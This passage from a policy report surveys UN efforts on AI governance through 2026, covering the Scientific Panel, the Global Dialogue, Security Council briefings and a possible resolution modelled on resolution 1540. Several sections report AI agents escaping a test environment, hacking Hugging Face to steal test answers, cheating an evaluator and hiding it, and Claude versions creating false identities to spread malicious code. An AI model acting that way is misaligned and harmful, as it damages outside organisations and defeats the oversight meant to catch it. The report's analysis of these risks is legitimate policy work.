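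The United States allowed the text to be adopted without a vote in August 2025, though at the same meeting it requested a vote on the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against. Six months later, an American diplomat called both AI bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The August consensus is therefore weak evidence of American support for the UN's work on AI.

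### Who sits on the Panel

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Guterres recommended 40 experts to the Assembly from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. One co-chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning.

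The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for the recorded vote "with sovereignty in mind". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that the United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he helped manage a leading state-owned bank.

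Britain made a more practical request, that the members agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and publish those procedures. This matters because the members come from such different fields. If 30 of them think a risk is serious and ten think it is far-fetched, readers need to know whether the report will give both views, only the majority's, or wording vague enough for all of them to accept.

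### What the Panel may and may not do

The Panel's job is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and allows it to add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. For example, the experts can write that current tests often miss dangerous behaviour in AI agents, but not that governments should therefore license the companies that build them.

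Under this mandate, the experts cannot demand a model from a company or inspect its records, so they depend on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

The Panel also has to answer questions. It updates the General Assembly up to twice a year and hears governments' views, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The co-chairs gave such a briefing on 19 June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has published an automatic transcript of it. Governments have much less control over the Panel than over the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

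The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its term began, and warned that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI can do. It published a brief on AI agents in September and one on testing in different languages in November. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

### The September brief on AI agents

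The brief that drew the most attention is about the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Besides the break-out and the hacking, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human had directed the individual steps. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel explains that it drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and wider research.

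The experts define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

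The experts drew two lessons from this. The first is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing, which a company can fix. The second, more worrying lesson is that agents can pick up unintended goals from the way companies now train them, then deliberately ignore safety rules and hide what they did. If that is right, a better-secured test environment will help only until an agent can plan around it.

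The experts did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring. They wrote that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. They also found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. For supporters of a new institution, this is the most useful finding in the brief because it gives countries a technical reason to pool their incident reports.

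The Panel kept to its mandate by listing approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. But its experts also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". At the UN, this phrase usually refers to the system, centred on the Security Council, in which states respond together to threats to peace. Although the Panel cannot recommend an institution, it can still influence which institutions seem relevant, and it published its brief two days before Bengio spoke to the Security Council.

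### Was it misalignment or bad management?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel blamed the model for a company's failings. Virginia Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so she does not oppose UN involvement in AI. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also object to wording about agents "willingly" making a "sacrifice", which they think treats plausible text as evidence of a mind.

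They would rather rely on liability, where a company pays for the damage it causes. The Panel mentioned liability but thought it hard to apply to advanced AI, because courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and some losses could be too large for one company to cover.

The critics are right that the word "misalignment" can make a company seem less responsible than it is, but they understate how much the Panel said about companies. The Panel said the immediate lesson was that security practices were missing, and it included a note that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. Liability also works badly for victims abroad, such as the hacked bank in Barbados that Mottley was asked about.

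This disagreement affects how much a UN safety body is needed. If the incident was mostly carelessness, American courts and regulators could prevent most repeats, and an international institution is less necessary. But if ordinary training can produce hidden goals, even a careful company could have the same problem, and outside testing becomes much more important. The incident alone cannot settle the question, because OpenAI's security was weak and its agents also exploited that weakness in ways the company had not intended.

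### Scientific rigour and political legitimacy

People who design scientific panels for governments disagree about how closely governments should be involved. One side puts legitimacy first, arguing that governments accept findings more readily when they had a say in choosing the authors and when experts from their own region took part. Even an excellent report will do little good if the Chinese or Brazilian government can dismiss it as Western science.

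The other side, which prioritises rigour, argues that governments may pick loyal authors if they help to choose them, and may remove whatever embarrasses them if they comment on the text. A panel that needs members from every region and many disciplines may also have few people who understand frontier models in detail.

In August 2024, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment with wide political support, while independent scientists write a narrower one about the risks of advanced AI.

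Something like this division now exists. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, covers the narrower subject. Bengio chaired its February 2026 edition (Bengio, 2026), and an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya and the EU, gave only technical feedback. The two assessments are less separate than the 2024 proposal suggested, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Panel. This probably helped the Panel to start quickly, but both assessments may miss anything he overlooks.

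The Panel's first year was better than those who worry about rigour might have expected. Its experts published a blunt analysis of a named American company within about two months of the incident. Geographic balance also seems to have improved some of the science. A panel drawn only from countries with frontier developers might not have studied so early how well models perform in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

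However, this has been a fairly gentle test of whether experts nominated by governments can write freely. The companies had already disclosed the incident, and a brief about it embarrassed OpenAI more than it embarrassed any government. A brief on how those governments use AI to watch their own citizens would be a much clearer test.

The Panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. There is little sign that the September brief favoured OpenAI, but readers can judge such ties properly only if they know how the Panel chooses its subjects and settles disagreements. In October, eight months after Britain asked for published procedures, Tucker and colleagues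 were still complaining that the Panel was opaque.

The Panel has also had mixed success in gaining legitimacy. Most governments that voted supported it, but the United States, which has the most power over frontier developers, voted against appointing its members. Adding experts from more regions would not change the US position, because the United States objects to the UN doing this work at all.

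### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it, and companies, researchers and civil society groups took part alongside governments.

More than four-fifths of the UN's members attended the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote before the session that broad participation was the main purpose of the Dialogue for many of the countries behind it.

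The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit, so more investment and cooperation are essential.
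- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost any government could accept these points without changing its policy. They are also the co-chairs' own account of what they heard, not a text that 163 delegations negotiated.

The delegations' statements suggest that they agreed less on human rights than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, and no reference to human rights in those of Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the Assembly in February, so its position evidently went further than the one its bloc could agree on.

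The three scholars thought access to technology was the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. They found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI that threatens peace or security. That finding is discouraging for the idea of a UN safety council, but it may already be out of date, because METR's report on the OpenAI incident came out in August, a month after the delegations left.

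The most important disagreement is about institutions. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". So governments have not yet agreed to found a safety body.

In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed a global roadmap, with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into practice, but the Geneva meeting produced neither. In September, the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) credited the first cycle with setting up the process, testing the format and finding broad areas of agreement. It added that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on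 substance harder.

Civil society groups were also positive, but wanted changes. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* welcomed the first session as a beginning and asked for the second to be more inclusive and rights-based. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) called the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other chances for countries to cooperate are shrinking rapidly. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI, was more impatient, writing of the risks that "the roadmap to address them is already in our hands" (*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, 2026).

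### Has anyone acted differently?

The Panel and the Dialogue have brought more countries into international discussions of AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never joined one before. Officials who spent two days discussing AI with colleagues from 160 countries may write better laws as a result, though it is too early to find many examples.

Companies that have changed their practices because of either body are much harder to find. Six American companies agreed to outside audits eight days after the Panel published its brief on AI agents, but their agreement was with the White House, which opposes the Panel. The incident discussed in the brief is a likelier cause of the agreement than the brief.

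The same problem arises with governments. Norway and Finland published their call on the day the brief came out, so the signatories were almost certainly reacting to the same events rather than to the Panel. The Panel is most likely to have influenced Guterres's proposal at Bridgetown in November that countries learn from near misses as well as serious incidents. Two months earlier, the Panel had reviewed how aviation does this. But Guterres had argued for creating the Panel, so he was already receptive to its work.

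The two bodies have not necessarily failed, because both are very new and neither was set up to enforce anything. The IPCC's history suggests that a scientific panel can help governments reach an agreement quickly and still leave the behaviour that caused the problem largely unchanged. Governments agreed on a climate treaty soon after the IPCC's first report, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50 per cent higher than they were then.

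The record is also little evidence of whether the UN could run a body that tests models or checks whether promises are kept. Choosing 40 experts and hosting a conference takes organisation, but neither required governments to open laboratories to inspection or disclose secrets. Supporters can fairly say that the UN did what governments asked of it, though sceptics can reply that governments asked for the two least demanding items on the Advisory Body's list.

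### New York, May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as its co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the discussion.

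The new co-chairs, Williams and Cha, have a harder task than their predecessors, who could summarize disagreements without resolving them. Williams and Cha have to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

A "common understanding" could still be very weak. Governments might agree that safety, access and children all matter, which they more or less did in Geneva. A more useful text would commit them to something they could check later, such as a shared format for incident reports. Costa Rica has already asked for one, and the Panel's findings support the idea. The United States would probably resist anything that looked like the start of regulation, and developing countries would want money for capacity-building in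 return.

Norway, Finland and the other September signatories could use the consultations to get a safety institution onto the list of priority areas before the review, but they would first have to explain what they mean by the term.

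## What the Security Council has done about AI, and what it could do

The Security Council is the only UN organ that could order every government to regulate frontier AI. It has discussed AI repeatedly since 2023 but has not yet imposed any new duties on governments.

### The meetings since 2023

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. This was more than three years before the September 2026 leaders' call. Russia's representative doubted that the Council should be discussing AI.

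| Date | Type of meeting | Convened by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Formal | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| December 2023 | Informal | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Hate speech and disinformation |
| December 2024 | Formal | United States | AI and international security |
| April 2025 | Informal | France, Greece and South Korea | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
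| September 2025 | Formal, open to non-members | South Korea | AI and international security |
| September 2026 | Formal, at ministerial level | France | Safety risks of frontier AI |
| November 2026 | Formal, during Latvia's presidency | Not reported | AI, drones and armed conflict |

The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, lists the first four meetings and the plan for the fifth. The informal meetings used the "Arria formula", named after a Venezuelan ambassador, which lets any member invite the others to hear speakers. Attendance is optional, and the Council cannot take decisions at these meetings.

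The Security Council's formal meetings on AI up to 2025 ended without a resolution or an agreed statement. AI does not have its own item on the agenda. The Council's record of the December 2024 meeting lists AI under "Maintenance of international peace and security", which can cover almost anything. In practice, the Council discusses AI when the member holding the monthly presidency wants to.

The American entry in the table is from the last weeks of the Biden administration. Nine months later, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. A permanent member's position can evidently change a good deal after an election.

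South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the September 2025 debate (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" and were especially worried about its military uses (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). A year later, the Council was discussing whether companies could control their own models.

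The Council returned to the subject of AI in war in November 2026, when Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Autonomous weapons and runaway commercial agents call for different rules, and a government may want the Council to deal with only one of them.

### Why France called the September 2026 meeting

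France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on 23 September. He gave his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent. His main reason was that serious accidents had happened that summer even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The company's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. Barrot writes that in one series of incidents, versions of Claude got into a company's infrastructure and created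 false identities to try to spread malicious code.

Barrot adds that it would be naive to think governments know about every incident. They knew about these largely because the companies disclosed them.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also justified bringing a commercial technology before the Council by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. On that view, frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security.

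This argument is strong for biological weapons, which the Council has treated as part of its remit for decades. It is weaker for the incident that prompted the meeting, in which one company's agents stole test answers from another company, because that looks more like a matter for the police. The intrusion into Australia's health database is closer to a matter for the Council, since an agent from one country entered another government's systems.

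The Council has interpreted its remit much more broadly than this before. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state had attacked another. The UN Charter doesn't define a "threat to the peace", so the Council can choose to treat AI as one.

### What the briefers asked for

Four people from outside government briefed the Council: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. According to Tan, all four said that the rapid development of AI brought risks and was hard to regulate.

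According to Stanciuc, Bengio made the most demanding request, which was for governments to license frontier AI. Companies would then need permission to develop or release certain models. He went further in the chamber than the Scientific Panel can in its reports.

He also asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, Xinhua reported. Without a common definition, a company could report a break-in as an ordinary software bug.

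Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose that anyone outside the company should judge the evidence. Besides common standards, he wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other. After such a warning, a power company could fix a security hole that one AI agent had found before another agent exploited it.

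Amodei's requests, described earlier, included common standards for testing and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Borenstein and Peltz reported that he and Altman also wanted the world to prevent any one company or country from gaining too much power over AI.

The companies say that competition makes it hard for them to slow down alone. Bengio disagreed. According to Stanciuc, he said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He is right that nothing physically stops them, but he was also asking for licensing, which makes more sense if voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough.

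Few of these requests need the Security Council. Engineers could agree on incident categories, and a network of testing institutes could run the secure channels. But licensing needs laws in the countries where developers work, and the Council could order states to pass them.

### How members responded

Barrot urged countries to make rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, 谭 reported. Miliband said the heads of the companies were right to tell governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". China wanted equal weight for development and security, and the United States said worries about control did not justify a pause or new global governance.

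Russia's deputy ambassador wanted people to stay in control of AI, but said each state should decide its own domestic controls. He also wanted international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus. His position would rule out an international inspector, but not a rule requiring every government to have some controls.

France scheduled a briefing, at which members hear speakers and respond. Neither Xinhua nor Borenstein and Peltz report that the Council adopted any text. Barrot calls the briefing the first step in an international regulatory effort that will take time but is irreversible. "Irreversible" seems too strong, since the next president of the Council can choose another subject.

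The Council can find it hard to agree on technology even when everyone accepts that it should deal with the underlying threat. Twelve days earlier, according to Global Issues, it was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over the references to particular groups and the new wording on technology.

### Four members speaking for themselves

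Governments that cannot get the whole Council to agree can still issue their own statement. Four members did this in late 2025 with a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. Pytlak describes it in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* and argues that it is now clear that AI affects international security, and that the question is how the Council can respond effectively.

A statement by four of the Security Council's 15 members is not a Council decision and binds no one, including the four. Its advantage is that nobody else can block or weaken it.

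Such statements can keep a subject under discussion after the Council has failed to act on it. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security in December 2021. Since 2023, a changing group of members has jointly pledged to keep raising the subject, particularly when one of them holds the presidency. They have held more meetings as a result, but the Council has not adopted the resolution.

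### What the Council could do in law

The Council's mildest step is to issue a press statement or a presidential statement, the second of which goes into its official record. Both kinds need the agreement of all 15 members. Because any elected member can block it, a presidential statement is in one respect harder to get than a resolution, which needs only nine votes and no veto.

The Council could also set up a subsidiary committee on AI, made up of the Council's own members. The committee might receive governments' reports on serious incidents, question companies and suggest subjects for the full Council to discuss. A few hired experts could do much of the work.

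Permanent members can normally block such committees, but in 1959 the Council created a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos even though the Soviet Union voted against it. The Council's president ruled that the decision was procedural and so could not be vetoed. The Soviet Union called the vote invalid. Supporters of an AI committee could try the same argument, but a committee created over American objections would be unlikely to get much information from American companies.

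Finally, the Council could impose binding duties. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can decide that a threat to the peace exists and order states to respond, with or without force. It usually aims these orders at one country or armed group, as when it bans arms sales to a government at war. But it has occasionally ordered all states to change their laws.

### Resolution 1540

The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Treaties already restricted what governments could do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but contained much less about private dealers and terrorists.

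Resolution 1540 covers "non-state actors", meaning people and organisations that are not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The Council gave every government three main duties:

1. Do not help non-state actors to get or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
2. Pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or helping others to do so.
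3. Control the materials, by keeping account of them, guarding them, and checking borders and exports.

The Council told states to write their own "appropriate effective" laws through their national procedures, so a country with a nuclear industry needs far more elaborate controls than an island that imports a few medical isotopes.

A committee of all 15 Council members and a small group of experts track what states do. Governments send the committee reports, and the experts fill in a table for each country showing which measures exist and which are missing. If a government lacks the money or skill to write an export law, the committee can put it in touch with another government that offers help. The committee does not investigate violations or punish anyone. The Council created the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until November 2032.

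Many governments missed the six-month deadline for their first report, but more than 180 states had sent at least one by the committee's 2022 review. Practical controls have lagged behind laws and reports. It is easier to outlaw owning a biological weapon than to know what is in every laboratory freezer, and a report can list a law that nobody enforces. No one can say how many attacks the resolution has prevented, since other laws and police work might have stopped the same people.

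Many governments, including Pakistan, also objected that 15 states were making law for everyone without the negotiation and ratification that a treaty needs. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, voted in favour after the sponsors revised the draft.

### What a similar resolution on AI would look like

Resolution 1540 already covers part of what Amodei requested. It requires states to prohibit private groups from making biological weapons, whether they learned how from a chatbot or a textbook. But a company that unknowingly sells such a group access to the chatbot has probably broken no law passed under the resolution.

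A new resolution could fill that gap by ordering each state to make developers on its territory test frontier models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A committee would collect reports on these national rules. No international inspector would have to enter a laboratory, which fits Russia's demand that states choose their own controls.

The committee could do less than the institution the September signatories want, because it would see laws and reports but not models. If a government said its developers had passed every test, the committee could not check. Barbados could still point to a legal duty when it asked Washington why nobody had reported an attack on its banks.

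A smuggler can look for the country with the weakest export controls, so every gap in compliance with resolution 1540 is a possible route for weapons materials. Frontier AI training happens in very few countries. If the United States and China both enforced the rules properly, it would matter little for now that 100 other states had not passed any, but perfect compliance everywhere else would hardly help if either of those two did not. For open-weight models, which anyone can retrain, the gaps would matter as much as they do for weapons materials.

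The drafters would also have to define what they were regulating. No treaty defines a frontier model or a dangerous capability, whereas the drafters of the 2004 resolution could rely on treaties that defined chemical and biological weapons. That resolution's definition of a non-state actor would not work either, because OpenAI and Anthropic are lawful companies and the new rules would cover their ordinary work.

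### The veto, and what might change

The permanent members accepted resolution 1540 partly because it left their own nuclear arsenals alone and made it harder for terrorists to get nuclear weapons. An AI resolution would put most of its burden on companies in the United States and China, both of which have a veto. The United States could veto any text that it considered global governance, and China could do the same if the text allowed foreigners to inspect its laboratories. In 2004, China insisted that the sponsors of resolution 1540 remove a reference to intercepting shipments from the draft.

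The other votes are not guaranteed. Only three of the Council's current members (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) signed the September leaders' call. Even with France and Britain, that makes five of the nine votes needed, and Denmark leaves at the end of December. Some elected members from developing countries would probably object, as Pakistan did, to a small group making rules for everyone, especially if those rules limited access to open models.

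If the Security Council created an AI committee whose mandate expired every few years, any permanent member could end its work by vetoing a renewal. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, although it had voted for those sanctions. The sanctions remained in force, but the experts had to stop work. Experts on an AI committee might hesitate to embarrass a government that could end their jobs.

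Still, the United States could later come to support such a resolution. President George W. Bush proposed what became resolution 1540 in September 2003, six months after invading Iraq without the Council's authorisation. His administration distrusted the UN, but it wanted every other country to have controls like its own. A later administration, or even the current one, might want the same for AI if it came to worry more about foreign developers than about limits on American ones.

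A resolution would have to be narrow. A duty to stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons has a much better chance of passing than a duty to slow down development, because none of the five permanent members wants terrorists to have those weapons. It would also help if the United States and China had already agreed through their bilateral channel on what counts as a serious incident. Neither would have to vote for the resolution, because both could abstain without blocking it.

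A disaster could change the politics quickly. The Council adopted resolution 1373, which ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It could move that fast partly because diplomats had already defined the offence in a 1999 treaty, even though only four states had ratified it. After an AI disaster, governments would have no such treaty to copy, and they might adopt whatever draft was available. Agreed definitions and tests would therefore be worth having beforehand, even if the permanent members do not currently intend to use them.

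## How coalitions of states get their issues onto the UN agenda

States without a Security Council veto, such as Norway, Finland, Kenya and Barbados, have to work mainly through the General Assembly and the meetings around it, where any member can start an initiative. The methods are old and most require few resources. By late 2026, states had tried all of them on AI.

### Drafts and co-sponsors

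Whoever writes the first draft of a resolution largely decides what other governments debate. Those governments can ask for changes, but they start from the sponsor's headings and vocabulary. A small mission with dozens of texts to follow will negotiate only a few words in each.

The United States and China each proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American draft was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Chinese draft was about helping countries build their own AI capacity.

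| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 | More than 140 |
| Main subject | Trustworthy AI that also helps sustainable development | Training, technology and cooperation for developing countries |
| Human rights | A central theme | A minor theme |
| Business and trade | Little | Wants an open business environment without discrimination |
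| Military AI | Left out | Left out |

The United States and China could easily back each other's resolutions because neither text created a body, a fund or a legal duty. The sponsors gained wording they could use later. The American phrase reappeared in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and China can cite its resolution's clause on discrimination whenever it complains about export controls on chips.

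States co-sponsor a draft by putting their names to it before the vote. This takes almost no effort, but undecided states can infer from a long list of co-sponsors that the text will probably pass with or without them. The Netherlands and South Korea collected such a list for a resolution on military AI. In November 2025 the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that 63 co-sponsors gave the text "a strong mandate", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that there were 66 by the time the full Assembly voted in December. The resolution passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions.

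The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but it opposed this resolution despite the list. It objected that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The process it objected to began with three days of informal talks in Geneva.

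Even official lists of sponsors need checking. The UN library's entry for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* names Russia as an additional sponsor, but Russia voted against the resolution, so the listing looks like a clerical mistake.

### Chairs and hosts

France got the Security Council to discuss frontier AI just by using its one-month presidency. A chair who also drafts the text under negotiation has more influence than a Council president. Spain and Costa Rica had this role for the resolution on the Scientific Panel, and the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch has had it since 2024 in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

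States discuss these weapons in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. Some wanted the group to require "meaningful human control", while others thought the right amount of control depended on the situation. In den Bosch put "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into his draft, and Bruun and colleagues report that most states endorsed the phrase in 2025. Both sides could accept this wording, though they still disagreed about whether the law already requires such control.

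The group also spent a long time debating what counts as an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, while most others thought selecting and engaging a target was enough. According to Bruun and colleagues, such technical-looking disputes reflect states' interest in how many weapons the rules will cover. Negotiators on AI safety could face a similar dispute over which models count as frontier models.

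The host of a summit chooses who is invited and what is discussed. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI in 2023, and took the subject to the General Assembly only afterwards, when they already knew who their supporters were. Barbados used the Bridgetown summit to put access and language on the agenda alongside safety. Global Issues reported beforehand that one roundtable would cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Without a negotiated outcome, governments could not block the result but also did not have to accept it.

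The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, played down Guterres's proposed framework, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". That probably made it easier for the United States to send a senior diplomat, but he also conceded part of what the September signatories want before bargaining began.

### Statements that others can join

The September leaders' call began with 20 countries and was open to others. It made decent progress over the next two months. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, Global Issues reported.

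An open statement is useful partly because it shows how many states support an issue. In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. When Austria and its partners put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject a year later, they already had a fair idea of how many governments would support them. Stop Killer Robots (2023), a coalition of campaign groups, described the resolution as building on the 2022 statement.

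Brazil did something similar in September 2025, when it spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from in den Bosch's draft. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Norway and Finland have fewer than half as many supporters as even the 2025 group. They could submit a resolution anyway, but they wouldn't know how the vote would go.

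### Scientists and campaigners

Many ideas that governments bring to the UN come from people outside government. In September 2025, during the Assembly's opening weeks, scientists and campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. These red lines are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on them by the end of 2026, with robust ways to enforce them.

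More than 300 prominent people signed the call, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, along with over 90 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and several Chinese research institutes. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said the call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The signatories may share that consensus, but none of the political leaders among them speaks for a national government, and no agreement appears close with less than four weeks left.

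The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but one of their examples is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which they say the United States and China have already accepted. In 2025, the First Committee voted on a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons. According to UN Press, the vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, France and Britain all voted against. France and Britain have said publicly that humans will stay in charge of their own arsenals, so they presumably objected to the resolution's text and to the Assembly telling them what to do.

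Campaigners may have had more influence in less visible ways. Finland's foreign minister and Singapore's digital minister spoke at an AI safety event during the same Assembly session, along with Bengio and Aguirre, and a year later both countries signed the leaders' call. This is weak evidence of influence, because the incidents of July 2026 came in between and alarmed many governments that had sent nobody to the event.

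### What the count of speeches measures

The number of leaders who raised AI at the UN rose from three in 2017 to 135 in September 2026, according to a count by Gill that Global Issues reported. The subject now gets onto the agenda without a few enthusiasts having to push for it.

But mentions don't always express support, and Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" also counts as a mention. Two months after those speeches, fewer than half of the 183 delegations that took part in the vote on Russia's fairly mild text on AI and development supported it.

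Now that many delegations care about AI, a coalition no longer has to explain why the UN should discuss it, but it faces more competition. A determined sponsor could have shaped the whole debate when only a few delegations were interested. There are now several rival drafts, calls and summits, each defining the problem differently.

### How norms spread

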